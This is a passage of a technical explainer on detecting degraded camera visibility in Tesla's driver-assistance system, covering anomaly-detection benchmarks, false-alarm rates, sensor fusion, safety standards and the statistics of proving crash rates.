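Even at an FPR95 of 6%, most flagged pixels can be false alarms, because normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones. In a picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, an obstacle of 50 by 50 pixels covers 2,500. Catching 95% of those at a false positive rate of 6% means flagging about 2,400 pixels correctly and 126,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flagged pixel in 50 belongs to the obstacle.

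Robin Chan and colleagues released the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark in 2021. Its RoadAnomaly21 set has unusual objects anywhere in the picture, while its RoadObstacle21 set considers only obstacles on the road. The benchmark scores whole objects as well as pixels, since pixel scores alone can hide a failure to detect small obstacles. If a picture contains one obstacle of 10,000 pixels and another of 100, a method that finds only the larger one has found 99% of the obstacle pixels but half of the obstacles.

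RbA, a method published in 2023, treats a pixel as unknown if the pixel scores low for every known category, which softmax probabilities would not reveal. Its average precision was about 94% on RoadAnomaly21 and 95% on RoadObstacle21. Its F1 score for whole objects was much lower, at roughly 50 to 60%, because it missed, broke up or falsely reported many objects even though it found most of the anomalous pixels.

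Neither benchmark addresses the main problem in the Tesla investigation. An anomaly detector looks for things in a picture that don't belong to a known category, but a vehicle completely hidden by fog leaves no unusual pixels to find. Fog and glare may also be familiar to the network. NHTSA calls them common, and the training data may have included thousands of foggy pictures with too little information to reveal a vehicle, in which case a monitor that detects only unfamiliar input would accept another such picture.

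### How false alarms limit a monitor

Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second and raises a false alarm on one good frame in 10,000. That is one false alarm every 1,000 seconds, or about every 17 minutes. If visibility becomes dangerous once in 100 hours of driving and the monitor always catches it, the driver gets about 360 false alarms for each real one. For one false alarm per real one, the monitor could misjudge only one good frame in 3.6 million.

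Waiting for two suspicious frames in a row would not fully solve this, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and whatever triggered a false alarm in one is probably still there in the next. If errors were independent, the chance of two false alarms together would be one in 100 million, or about one in 2,800 hours of driving. Waiting longer removes more false alarms but leaves the driver less time to react. At 60 mph, the car travels 27 metres during a one-second delay.

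Drivers who get many false alarms learn to ignore them, so a developer has a reason to make the alert less intrusive or its threshold stricter. Either change makes a real problem easier to miss. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested the effect on safety. It also asked whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility had caused the system to miss more real hazards. The public file doesn't contain Tesla's answers.

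The right threshold depends on how the car responds. Sounding a chime or braking suddenly by mistake does much more harm than needlessly slowing by 5 mph. A monitor could therefore slow the car slightly on weak evidence and sound the alarm only when the evidence is stronger.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

One argument for using only cameras is that people drive by sight, on roads whose signs, lights and markings are designed for eyes. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car, which gives the manufacturer far more training data than a small fleet with expensive sensors would. Musk also argues that adding radar increases risk, because when radar and cameras disagree, it is unclear which is right.

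The problem he describes is real. Suppose that in fog the cameras miss 10% of the vehicles ahead and the radar misses 5%, independently of each other. If the car brakes whenever either one reports a vehicle, it misses only 0.5%, but it brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when both do, most false alarms disappear, but it misses 14.5%, more than with either sensor alone. Older automotive radars made this worse because they could hardly tell a stopped car from a bridge or a metal plate in the road, so many systems ignored stationary objects.

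But a car does not have to apply the same rule in all conditions. Suppose that before either sensor reports anything, the odds that a vehicle is ahead are 1 to 10, and that a radar signal is 20 times as likely with a vehicle there as without one. The cameras report nothing. In clear air they detect 99% of vehicles and have false alarms 1% of the time, so their silence is strong evidence and the probability of a vehicle is 2%. In fog they detect only 20%, so their silence means little:

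$$\frac{1}{10}\times 20\times\frac{0.80}{0.99}\approx 1.6$$

Odds of 1.6 to 1 are a probability of 62%. The same disagreement should be nearly harmless in sunshine but a reason to brake in fog. The car can distinguish these cases only if it can measure its cameras' visibility, so it still needs a degradation detector even with extra sensors.

The sensors also fail in different conditions. Automotive radar uses wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, several hundred times the size of a typical fog droplet, so it passes through fog with little loss. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but its wavelength is close to that of visible light, so fog scatters it too. The argument for radar is therefore stronger than that for lidar in the conditions of the NHTSA case.

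### What the standards ask of developers

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design cannot cope with a situation, typically a camera blinded by the sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to identify conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, improve the system or restrict its use, and test the known scenarios. They also have to search for unknown scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

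ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. Developers should derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data represent the conditions of use, and keep monitoring the system after release. They should also argue that the system is safe, with evidence for each step. For a degradation detector, the evidence would include how many foggy pictures it trained on and how often it missed fog, which is much of what NHTSA asked Tesla for.

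Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles. Developers choose their own acceptance criteria and have to justify them. NHTSA doesn't assess Tesla against either standard in its public documents.

### Three hundred million miles without a failure

Suppose a developer wants to show by driving alone that a system causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is near the rate of road deaths in the United States. If crashes occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is *e*^(−*rN*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than *r*, this chance must be at most 5%:

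$$e^{-rN}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\ge\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3.0}{10^{-8}}=300\ \text{million miles}$$

One crash during the test raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need almost 14 years to cover the first 300 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used this argument in a 2016 report for RAND, a research institute, to conclude that developers cannot prove that a car is safe by test driving before release.

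A company with millions of customers can collect the miles much faster. In one of the posts that NHTSA quotes, Tesla claims that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that pace, it would cover 300 million miles in 35 hours.

People drive many of those miles themselves, though, and supervise FSD on the rest. A long record without crashes therefore shows that the driver and the system are safe together, not that the system would be safe without the driver. A major software update also changes the system being tested, so a developer can't simply add miles driven before the update to miles driven after it.

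If one mile in 100 is in fog or glare, showing the same rate for those conditions takes 30 billion miles in total. If the company's data also capture only half of the crashes, then 300 million miles with none on record show only that the rate is below two per 100 million. The labelling problem that Tesla described to NHTSA therefore affects estimates of the crash rate as well as the count of nine.

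Developers can reduce the burden with simulation, closed tracks and deliberate tests in fog. These methods can find failures quickly, but the results depend on how well the tests represent real roads.

### What crash rates can show about sensors

The best published figures for cars with cameras, radar and lidar come from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but they published their method and the paper passed peer review. The distance is too short to reveal much about deaths, because by the same formula, even 56.7 million miles without a fatal crash would only show that the rate of fatal crashes is below about five per 100 million miles.

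Tesla also publishes crash figures in which cars on FSD travel several times as far between crashes as the average American car. This comparison is weaker, because the cars are newer than average, a driver is supervising, and the mix of roads may differ. Suppose, for example, that people and a driving system both have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in cities. If the system does 80% of its miles on motorways and people do 40%, the system averages 0.8 crashes per million miles and people average 1.4. The system then appears 43% safer, although it has the same crash rate as people on each kind of road.

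Even perfect crash figures for both companies would not isolate the effect of the sensors. Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in their software, their detailed maps, the areas where they operate and the absence of a driver, and any of these differences could explain a lower crash rate.

A comparison within Tesla's own fleet would be more informative, because the company removed radar from cars that otherwise stayed much the same. NHTSA asked Tesla for any validation tests in poor visibility from before and after the change in 2021, the role of each sensor in every version since 2020, and monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024. The mileage would make it possible to calculate recent crash rates, although it is not broken down by visibility. Cars with and without radar would still differ in age and software, so the comparison would need to match them carefully on both.
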